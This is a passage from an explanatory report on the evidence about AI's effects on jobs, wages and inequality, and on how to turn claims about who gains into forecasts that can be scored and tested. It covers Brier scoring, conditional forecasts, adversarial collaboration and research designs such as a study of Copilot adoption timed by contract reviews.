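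These studies are strong but not decisive evidence against the claim that AI is replacing young workers. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, which would hide any jobs it removed. Firms that don't use AI may hire less because they are losing customers to those that do, or because they expect to need fewer people soon. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before much of the recent widening in the American gap.

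Evidence from Texas supports the other side. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith compared advertisements for different occupations within the same industry. By early 2025, occupations in which Claude users had automated an extra tenth of the tasks had about 8% fewer advertisements. Firms that relied more on such occupations before ChatGPT had also cut their job advertisements by 8% to 9% by early 2026, so new firms with few employees don't explain the decline. Comparing occupations within an industry rules out a general slump in technology as the cause, but not remote work. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

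### Where the jobs data agree

A fall in hiring should eventually make it harder for graduates to find work. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 usually peaks in June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that this group's unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't increased significantly either.

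This doesn't contradict the ADP results, because a graduate who can't find a job as a programmer may take one as a waiter. If many graduates were doing this, more of them would be in jobs that don't require a degree. According to *Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute think tank, the share of graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than in 2017. Either the displaced graduates have found other graduate jobs, or there are too few of them for a national survey to detect.

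Studies of the whole labour market also find little change. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab examine how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They found broad stability, whereas large-scale automation should have left fewer people working in the occupations at greatest risk. SIEPR reports that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth.

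These results are strong evidence against mass job losses so far, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree have not occurred, but weak evidence about young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to about 1% of all workers, which would barely change a national total.

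### What has happened to wages?

Employment in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI fell by 1% between late 2022 and early 2026, but wages there rose by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and wages rose by 16.7%. These figures come from *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, by Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

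Average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. Suppose a firm has three junior employees on $1,000 a week and seven senior ones on $2,000. If one junior employee leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement, average pay rises from $1,700 to about $1,780. The ADP records partly avoid this problem because researchers can use them to follow people who stay at the same firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these people's base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young people showed no clear link with exposure. Both differences are small, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

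Across 205 occupations, Davis found no overall relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth. But the relationship varied with how much more an occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. In occupations that pay nothing extra for experience, wages grew 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation of additional exposure. In those that pay a lot more for it, such as law, wages grew about 0.2 points faster. He infers that AI replaces textbook knowledge but makes experience more valuable.

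If Davis is right, AI could widen the pay gap between junior and senior staff, although the support-centre study found that it narrows the gap in their output. Both could be true, because the novices in the study already had jobs. But Davis's estimates are small, and they compare occupations, so they don't directly show how junior and senior pay changed within an occupation.

Others find that AI is already holding down pay, especially for the lowest paid. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report by the investment firm Apollo, compares pay and employment from 2015 to 2025 in occupations with high and low use of Claude. Edlich and Slok estimate that heavy use lowered real wage growth by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated reduction was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, with no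 significant effect for top earners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, a change in jobs and hardly any in pay. The figure for service workers is hard to believe, because few of them do work that people give to Claude, and a handful of unusual occupations could have produced it. Until other researchers reproduce the result with data on individual workers, the ADP and Danish records deserve more weight.

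### Have the gains gone to owners?

If AI has made workers more productive without raising their pay, the benefit may have gone to the owners of the firms that use AI, the owners of the firms that sell it, or customers who pay lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether Danish employers kept the gains as profit, because their financial data on firms end in 2022.

National figures don't settle what effect AI has had so far either. In the latest figures that Karger and colleagues gave their forecasters, the labour share was 55.5% and the top 10% held 71.2% of wealth. The labour share was already falling before the AI boom, and the wealth share is within its usual range.

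Any effect of AI on the labour share so far would also be too small to detect. Edlich and Slok's estimate, among the most pessimistic, implies that workers lose $28 billion a year. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would lower the labour share by about 0.1 percentage points, less than it often moves in a year for other reasons.

AI could change the wealth share more quickly, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wealthiest tenth own 71 of a total of 100, including 30 in shares, and everyone else owns 29, including 4 in shares. If share prices rise by 20%, the wealthiest tenth will have 77 and everyone else 29.8, so the top share will go up from 71% to about 72%. To attribute such a rise to AI, economists would have to know what shares would have been worth without it. The gain would also disappear if investors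 stopped expecting higher profits.

Leigh and the IMF's researchers both argue that most of the gains will go to capital. They may well be right, but their argument still rests on models, because no data yet show that AI has raised the wealth share or lowered the labour share.

### Differences between countries

Junior hiring has also declined outside the United States. Lambert and Schindler found a decline in all four countries they studied, including Australia, and Humlum and Vestergaard found something similar in Denmark. However, a government report that Leigh cites concluded that entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up. Both findings could be right, since juniors can become a smaller share of new hires while most young people still find work.

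Much less is known about poorer countries. Leigh fears for India and the Philippines, which earn a lot by selling office services to foreign companies. Online freelance work probably gives the best early evidence of AI's effects, because clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, without dismissing anyone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on freelance platforms, while demand for AI-related work grew. Those figures don't show which countries' freelancers lost work or who got the new jobs. The Kenyan experiment suggests that access to AI won't automatically help poorer entrepreneurs catch up, but it tested only one tool in one country.

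### How strong is the evidence?

The table sorts the main claims by how well the evidence supports them. They all concern AI's effects up to mid-2026 at the latest, and the Danish evidence is a year and a half older.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps weaker workers most on simple tasks | Well supported | Several experiments agree |
| AI has not caused mass unemployment | Well supported | Payrolls and national surveys agree |
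| Young Americans have lost ground in exposed office jobs | Well supported, but the size is uncertain | The gap is much smaller in national data |
| AI caused that loss | Contested | Remote work and education could explain much of it |
| AI has changed average pay in exposed jobs | Contested | Most studies find little change, but one finds large losses |
| AI helps weaker workers most on complex tasks | Contested | Experiments disagree |
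| AI has narrowed pay gaps between junior and senior staff | Unmeasured | Experiments measure output, and wage studies compare occupations |
| AI has shifted income or wealth to owners | Unmeasured | Any effect is hard to separate from older trends and share prices |
| AI has widened income gaps between countries | Unmeasured | Most studies cover rich countries |

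## How can a claim about winners and losers be turned into a forecast that can fail?

Nobody can yet measure whether AI has shifted wealth towards its owners, but people who disagree about whether it will can write down now what they expect the figures to be. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, observes that most policy debates contain clashing predictions, and that the theories behind them usually survive when the predictions fail. Vague wording makes this easy, because whoever made the prediction can almost always argue that it came true.

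### From a slogan to a forecast

The claim "AI will widen inequality" would be true in nearly any future, since some measure of inequality will probably rise somewhere. Lee argues that a prediction about AI and work must specify the outcome, the level (such as a firm or a country) and the period. The table adds these and other missing details to the claim one at a time.

| Version of the claim | What people could still argue about |
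|---|---|
| AI will widen inequality | Between whom, in what, and by when |
| The wealthiest tenth of American households will own a larger share of household wealth | Whose figures to use |
| The same, according to the World Inequality Database | When to check |
| The same, in 2030 | Whether a rise from 71.2% to 71.3% counts |
| The same, and the share will be at least 74% | How sure the forecaster is |
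| There is a 70% chance of this | What to do if statisticians revise the data |

The choice of data source matters because a top-10% wealth share of 74% would be a modest rise in the database but an enormous one in the Federal Reserve's accounts, which put the share at only about two-thirds. The 74% threshold is useful because the share in the database has not been that high since at least the mid-1980s, and informed people disagree about whether it will get there. A threshold of 95% would be just as precise but less useful, because both sides would give it almost no chance.

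Small slips in wording can spoil a question. Karger and colleagues asked economists about the share of wealth held by the wealthiest 10% of individuals, but the explanation below the question referred to households, a mistake they acknowledge in a footnote. They also asked about "care and service occupations" but defined them by industry, so an accountant at a private hospital counts as a care worker.

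Data can also arrive late. The latest wealth figure that Karger's team could show people in late 2025 was for 2023, so the figure for 2030 may not appear until 2032. Forecasters could use either the first figure published or the figure as it stands on a later date, as long as they all agree on which one in advance.

A change of method causes more trouble, because it can move every year's figure at once. Suppose statisticians start to value pensions differently, which lowers the whole series by 2 points, so that 2023 becomes 69.2%. If the share then rises by 3 points, it reaches 72.2% and misses the threshold, although it would have passed under the old method. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting the change within a single release of the data. The resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the forecast came true, might then read:

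> The World Inequality Database release available on 31 December 2032 will show that the top-10% wealth share in the United States was at least 2.8 percentage points higher in 2030 than in 2023. If the database no longer publishes the series, a panel named today will choose the closest substitute.

This forecast can fail, but it is no longer about AI, so a boom in share prices unrelated to AI could make it come true.

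### Scoring the forecasters

Suppose Clara gives this forecast a 70% chance and Omar gives it 20%. A scoring rule is a formula that grades such probabilities once the outcome is known. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

| Forecast | Score if the share rises enough | Score if it doesn't |
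|---|---|---|
| Clara, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Omar, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Clara believes 70% and says so, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. She would expect 0.30 if she said 100% and 0.25 if she said 50%.

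Ranges can be checked too. Suppose a forecaster answers many questions with a low and a high figure, each time giving an 80% chance that the truth will fall between them. About eight in ten outcomes should fall within their ranges. If only half do, the forecaster was overconfident.

A single question can't do much to settle the disagreement between Clara and Omar. A large enough rise in the share is 3.5 times as likely on Clara's view as on Omar's. If it happens, a reader who trusted both equally beforehand should think there is a 78% chance that Clara's view is the better one, and a 22% chance that Omar's is better and something unlikely happened.

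Suppose instead that they disagreed in the same way about ten unrelated questions and seven of the events happened. The odds in Clara's favour would then be about 340 to 1. But questions about one economy are rarely unrelated. A surge in share prices would raise the wealth share of the top 10%, the top 1% and the top 0.1% together, so three questions would count as little more than one. It helps to spread the questions across countries, years and outcomes, such as the pay ratio, the labour share and the hiring of young people. The forecasting site Metaculus has started to do something like this for jobs. Its *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes a public page that combines many people's forecasts for a range of occupations.

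Clara should also have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that past trends will continue. She could beat Omar in every round and still predict less accurately than that rule.

### If AI advances quickly

Conditional forecasts can show how much of a dispute is about AI. Suppose Clara thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid AI progress. She gives the rise in the wealth share a 76% chance if progress is rapid and 68% if it isn't, which average out to her 70%. Omar thinks rapid progress has a one-in-ten chance, and he gives the rise a 29% chance with it and 19% without it. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to Clara's forecast and 10 to Omar's, so they nearly agree about how much difference it would make, even though they had seemed to disagree about AI. Most of their dispute must concern something else, perhaps share prices or taxes.

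A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition comes true, so somebody has to decide whether progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to have a panel of experts vote on it. In an early survey, FRI asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid" while believing it had no chance of winning the vote. Readers pointed this out in the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report. Karger's team avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a scenario would get the most votes.

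Conditional forecasts can also cover differences between countries. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported that, with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and developing economies by about 6%, compared with recent rates of about 2% and 4.4%. AI would therefore raise growth more in rich countries, but poorer ones would still grow faster, by a smaller margin than now. People who predicted that "AI will help poor countries catch up" and people who predicted the opposite could both cite these numbers, so a resolution criterion would have to specify whether the prediction is judged by the growth rates or by the change in the margin.

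### If governments act

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if the United States adopted exactly one of six policies by the end of 2026, or none of them. In the rapid scenario, economists expected a large retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by 1 percentage point in 2030. But they gave the programme only a 10% chance of becoming law and rapid progress a 14% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen, so that anyone can check the forecast, is about 1.4%. Policy forecasts are more likely to be scored if they concern laws that have a serious chance of passing, or that some states will pass and others won't.

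A conditional forecast also doesn't have to be about cause and effect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of an election. Voters may throw out the governing party because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow the opposition's victory even if the opposition didn't cause it. Similarly, governments may be most likely to tax capital when wealth inequality is already soaring, so a forecaster could expect a higher wealth share if the tax passes and still believe that the tax lowers it.

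Adding more conditions to a forecast helps, such as assuming the same wealth share and the same share prices on the day of the vote. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to work through. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do it cheaply. He reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun the real economy this way, so skill at the game would be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the economy.

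### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an economist warns that employment of young people in office jobs exposed to AI will fall by another 10% by 2029. In response, politicians subsidise these workers' wages, and employment holds steady. Her critics say she was wrong, while she says the warning worked. If she published only the warning, nobody can tell who is right.

She could have published four numbers instead: a 60% chance of the fall without a subsidy, a 25% chance with one, a 50% chance that the subsidy would pass, and therefore a 42.5% chance of the fall overall. When the subsidy passes and employment holds up, she scores 0.06 for her forecast with the subsidy and 0.18 for her overall forecast. The 60% forecast isn't scored because the subsidy passed. If she had published only a warning of 60%, she would have scored 0.36, a worse result, because her warning persuaded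 people to act.

Counting the 60% as correct would be too generous, however, because any pessimist whose forecast failed could then claim that the warning had prevented the harm. The forecaster should say beforehand which policies would count as a response and how large they would have to be. She should also make the same forecast for particular states or countries that may not act. If young people keep their jobs there too, the warning was probably wrong. This is only a partial test, since places that decline to act may do so because they have less to fear. Critics of the Green Revolution did prompt improvements in farm credit, but few had written down what they expected to happen without those improvements, which is partly why people still argue about whether the critics were right.

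Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If students avoid accountancy because they read that the profession is doomed, the number of accountants will fall whether or not AI can do the work. But a fall caused by students staying away should raise accountants' pay, so forecasting both employment and pay can help distinguish it from a fall caused by AI.

### Adversarial collaboration

Precise wording helps only if both sides accept it. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, promoted adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he says the idea grew out of a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result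 came out as he had predicted, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit" and said he did the same when she tested his theory.

Under Kahneman's later protocol, the two sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose another. A neutral arbiter records everyone's predictions. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Adversarial Collaboration*, the two sides also discuss beforehand which results would change their minds. All three experimental collaborations that Kahneman joined had messy results, and in each, both sides made wrong predictions. He came to think this was a good outcome, because researchers working alone tend to choose experiments that suit their own theories.

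Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they had updated their views, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said the answer was complicated. One respondent said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." These results are a little more encouraging than Kahneman's view that people hardly ever change their minds about anything important. The true rate of change is probably lower than the survey suggests, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and scholars may like to think they are open-minded.

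In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and measured how their forecasts changed. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments weren't the reason for their change. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025.

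### Looking for cruxes

The main task in that project was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change minds on both sides. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tests whether AI models can find them and includes a usable method. The method is to break the main question into four to eight smaller ones, keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and concentrate on the ones that would shift the final probability most.

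Clara and Omar might try the question of whether the American labour share will fall below 54% by the end of 2028.

| | Now | Chance that the labour share falls below 54% | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 70% | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| Omar | 20% | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Gap | 50 points | | 40 points | 40 points |

Each person's two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each outcome, must average to their present forecast. For Clara, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. Whatever happens to the labour share, the gap between the two people's forecasts will shrink by a fifth, from 50 points to 40.

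One of the best questions FRI examined that would resolve by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The figure is low partly because, as FRI explains, if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The groups also tended to have different cruxes, so an answer that changed the worriers' forecasts would often have little effect on the sceptics'.

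Neither group treated the near-term economic effects of AI as a strong crux, but their dispute was about extinction. In a dispute about income and wealth, early economic data bear much more directly on the outcome, so good cruxes should be easier to find.

### Asking the same people again

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Ordinary surveys usually question different people each time, so they can't show whether individuals have changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real learning from noise and identify the experts who learn best from new evidence.

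In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question for the first time, asking panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their answers from nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Of the individual panellists, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more and 11% fell by more.

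These people had watched nine months of AI progress but hadn't spent two months arguing with each other. This suggests that new evidence may reduce disagreement more than debate does. The comparison is loose because the two projects asked different people different questions, and we can't tell from anyone's answer about AI's importance who will gain from it.

### Markets and study results

Prediction markets make people commit to a forecast by having them bet on it. They became a multi-billion-dollar industry this year, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). They are less useful for questions about who gains from AI, because traders prefer events that end soon and a bet on 2030 ties up their money for years. If a market is conditional on a new tax and the tax doesn't pass, the organisers have to refund everybody. Hardly anyone has traded on Manifold's *Share of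 US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money market based on a LEAP question, and the probability is spread across answers ranging from less than 5% of hours to more than half.

Another approach is to collect predictions about studies that don't have results yet. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which economists set up in 2020, researchers can describe a study and gather forecasts of what it will find. Answers arrive in months instead of decades. If Leigh and Manning had each predicted how much chatbots would raise Danish workers' pay before anyone saw the data, the finding of almost no effect would have been some evidence about whose view to trust. Without recorded predictions, either could say afterwards that he had expected it.

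### What the numbers leave out

One objection, which has some merit, is that forecasters will choose what is easy to measure and neglect what matters. The United States publishes its labour share every quarter, but nobody regularly publishes how many displaced typists found decent work, and many poor countries have little data on informal workers. If only scored claims get attention, these people could disappear from the debate.

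LEAP has also asked about some outcomes that are harder to measure. Its experts expected American chatbot users to want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, a benefit that GDP mostly leaves out. Forecasters also expected the world's average life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most scenarios. But that average has barely moved in over a decade, so a prediction that it will stay flat is unlikely to fail and doesn't reveal much about AI. The average also doesn't show which people became happier or less happy.

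A better reply is to pay for the missing measurement. A government could commission a survey that follows 5,000 people who leave shrinking occupations, and both sides could predict what share will earn less three years later. This costs far more than looking up the wealth share, and no number can measure some losses, such as a town's loss of purpose when its main employer closes. Authors should still describe those losses in words, without claiming that a score has settled the dispute about them.

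### Waiting 25 years

Many predictions of who will gain or lose from AI are about 2050, and a government deciding on taxes in 2027 can't wait for the result. It can use short-run indicators, but only if they predict the long-run outcome. Early signs misled people in the first years of the Green Revolution, when wealthy farmers adopted the new seeds first. Early adoption poorly predicted who would eventually plant them.

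Researchers can test an indicator against past cases. Suppose they collected 40 cases from different countries and found that the labour share dropped sharply within five years in 20 of them. If the top-10% wealth share rose over the next 20 years in 14 of those cases, but in only eight of the other 20, the chance of a rise would be 70% after a sharp drop and 40% otherwise. The drop would then be a useful but far from certain indicator. They should then test it on cases they hadn't used to find the pattern, and check whether it improves on a forecast based only on the existing trend in wealth. Like Clara and Omar, forecasters can also say now how they would change their 2050 forecast if the indicator moved. If Clara would raise hers by much more than history supports, she should have a reason to think AI is different.

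However, good short-run forecasters may not be good long-run ones. FRI says it is an open question how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should count in favour of its views about 2100. As another way to judge long-run forecasters, its tournament on existential risk asked people to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents may well deserve more trust, but the test measures knowledge of what others think. If most of those others are wrong, as most forecasters recently were about AI progress, the person who best predicts their opinions may be wrong too.

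Even with a perfect indicator, the government would have to decide under uncertainty. It could pass a law now that takes effect only if the indicator crosses a threshold. To do so, politicians would at least have to agree on a resolution criterion.

### Who would agree to be scored?

People who write reports have little to gain from making forecasts that can be scored. A wrong forecast can embarrass them for years, while a bold, vague warning attracts attention and can't be proved wrong. Few of the economists and AI experts whom Karger's team contacted finished the survey, though its length must have put many off. Kahneman once invited two critics, whom he had considered friends, to replace a published quarrel with a joint project. They refused, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. When he later worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist from a rival camp, people on both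 sides objected to the collaboration itself.

Someone other than the author can often score a forecast. Todd graded other people's AI forecasts without needing their permission, and Karger's team plans to compare economists, AI experts and superforecasters as the results come in. An outsider who scores a vague report must first translate it into numbers, and the author may call the translation unfair. The outsider can send the author the proposed forecast and invite corrections before the outcome is known. An author who won't correct it or offer a better one has weaker grounds to complain later.

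The funders of these reports have more power than the people who grade them. Ministries and foundations could require ten forecasts, each with a probability and a date, in the appendix of every impact assessment they fund. Authors might pick safe questions, so the funder should choose some of the questions and put the same ones to authors who disagree. Isch and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences could organise adversarial collaborations, which until now have mostly begun by chance.

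## What evidence would settle the main disputes?

A scored forecast can show who was right about an outcome without showing what caused it. Someone who blames AI for the shortage of junior office jobs and someone who blames remote work may both expect the shortage to get worse. To settle their dispute, they need an observation that only one explanation makes likely, such as the wage premium for pencil users in the dispute over whether using computers raised pay.

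The table suggests such observations for four disputes about AI. The waiting times are rough guesses and assume that researchers can get the data.

| Dispute | One view predicts | The rival view predicts | Data needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI narrow pay gaps among workers? | Experience earns less extra pay, and well-paid exposed occupations lose ground | Experience earns more, and those occupations pull ahead | Individual pay records with occupation and employer's AI use | 2–3 years within occupations, 5–10 between them |
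| Did AI cause the fall in young workers' employment? | Junior hiring falls after a firm adopts AI | Junior hiring follows remote work or the business cycle, whether or not the firm adopts AI | Hiring records by age, linked to AI adoption | 1–3 years |
| Does AI move income from labour to capital? | Profits rise where firms use AI, and stay high | Competition lowers prices until profits return to normal | Firms' accounts and prices, linked to AI use | About 5 years for income, longer for wealth |
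| Do poorer countries fall behind? | They lose office work to AI and use it little themselves | Their firms, schools and clinics adopt it and improve | Service exports, and surveys of AI use | 2–3 years for exports, 10 or more for incomes |

### Where the rival views part

People who argue about pay gaps often mean different gaps, so they need two tests. Within an occupation, the test is whether AI shrinks or increases the extra pay for experience. If AI lets a novice support agent work nearly as well as a veteran, and pay follows output, that extra pay should shrink at firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that haven't yet. If AI supplies textbook knowledge and makes experience scarcer, as Davis infers, the extra pay should grow. Researchers would have to follow workers who leave as well as those who stay.

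Between occupations, the test is whether the pay of well-paid workers in jobs exposed to AI rises or falls relative to that of other workers. Anton Shenk, in AI Frontiers, suggests watching for pay gaps that shrink faster than retraining and new licences could explain. That would mean AI was mastering hard tasks. He saw no such narrowing in May 2026. This test takes longer because people also respond to AI by choosing different careers.

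The dispute over young workers should be the quickest to settle, because firms can change their hiring within months. If AI is the cause, exposed jobs that people have to do on site should decline too. If the cause is a weak market for new staff, junior hiring should recover when other hiring does, so the next general recovery in hiring will be a good test of this explanation. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that similar relative declines accompanied the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI.

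Another test is whether the decline is larger for junior workers than for senior ones. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a study of online job advertisements in which vacancies in exposed occupations declined after ChatGPT's release, but junior vacancies did not fall significantly more than senior ones.

Both sides of the dispute over capital and labour accept that machines will do more of the work, but they disagree about who keeps the savings. To settle this, economists need to look at an industry several years after it adopts AI, when competitors have had time to copy the early adopters. The national labour share is a much less precise test. The economists in Karger's survey expect it to fall slightly by 2030, which the older downward trend might produce without AI. The fall to 52% that they expect with rapid progress would be harder to explain that way. Economists should also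 subtract depreciation from capital income, because AI chips need replacing after a few years and the money spent on replacements doesn't make their owners richer.

Since share prices depend on expected profits, a rise in the top-10% wealth share would be better evidence if the profits had already arrived.

For poorer countries, growth figures will be the slowest guide to AI's effects, because harvests, wars and commodity prices move them every year. Exports of office services should react sooner. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found no sign that multinationals moved hiring to India after adopting an AI coding assistant. If anything, hiring slowed slightly more there than at home. This is weak evidence for the pessimists, and it covers only programming.

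Freelance platforms could provide evidence even sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. If platforms published earnings by country, researchers could check whether freelancers in Kenya or the Philippines lost more than those in Canada. But the optimists mainly hope for better teaching, health care and small businesses, which neither export records nor freelance platforms cover.

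### How to isolate AI's effect

Firms that adopt AI differ in other ways from firms that don't, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Reverse causation is also possible. Lee points out that a shortage of workers can lead firms to invest in AI.

An employer can avoid this problem by giving AI to randomly chosen workers, or by introducing it team by team and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting. If the order has nothing to do with how well the teams were doing, the difference between them is the effect of AI. This design gives the most credible results about output, but much weaker ones about pay and jobs, because employers usually set pay scales for everyone at once, and the people a company decides not to hire are never in the experiment.

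Randomly choosing which firms get AI would show its effect on hiring, but few large companies would let a researcher decide when they buy software. The next best option is to link payroll or other employment records to each firm's actual use of AI. The main weakness of this approach is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may already differ from other firms. Raymond and Dillon found that early users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were already hiring more people each month before it launched. This may be why another study, cited in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), associates Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

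Raymond and Dillon got around the problem by using the timing of contract reviews. The 5,414 multinational firms they studied employ 38% of American programmers. These firms already paid GitHub to manage their code and reviewed that contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. A review brought together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who would have to approve any new tool, so it was the easiest time to add Copilot. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot early, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

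A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Since the reviews changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and dismissals didn't increase.

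Ordinary budget cycles are unlikely to explain the result, because review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals after it. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to promote the product.

Raymond and Dillon provide the strongest evidence so far that AI has reduced hiring of a particular group of young workers. But they also attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to causes other than AI adoption, which supports the other side of the dispute. Their data end in June 2025 and cover an assistant that mostly suggested code and answered questions, so newer AI agents could have quite different effects.

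A third design compares similar workers in workplaces that use AI differently, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. It requires no experiment, so it can cover a whole country. But workers who look alike in official records may differ in ambition or talent, and the more ambitious may pick more modern employers.

All three designs can miss effects that spread through the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms with AI and firms without it each employ 1,000 junior programmers. The firms with AI cut back to 900, and the other firms hire the 100 people who would have had those jobs. A comparison shows 200 fewer jobs at the firms with AI, although total employment hasn't changed. Now suppose the firms with AI keep all 1,000 and take customers from the others, which cut back to 800. The gap is again 200 jobs, this time apparently in AI's favour, but total employment has fallen by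 200.

Comparing whole regions, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with robots, would include more of these effects. But robots are installed in particular factories, while a new chatbot becomes available almost everywhere at once, so it's hard to find regions that AI hasn't reached. Economists will probably still need a model to extend findings from firms to the whole economy, and they can dispute its assumptions.

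### When "no effect" means little

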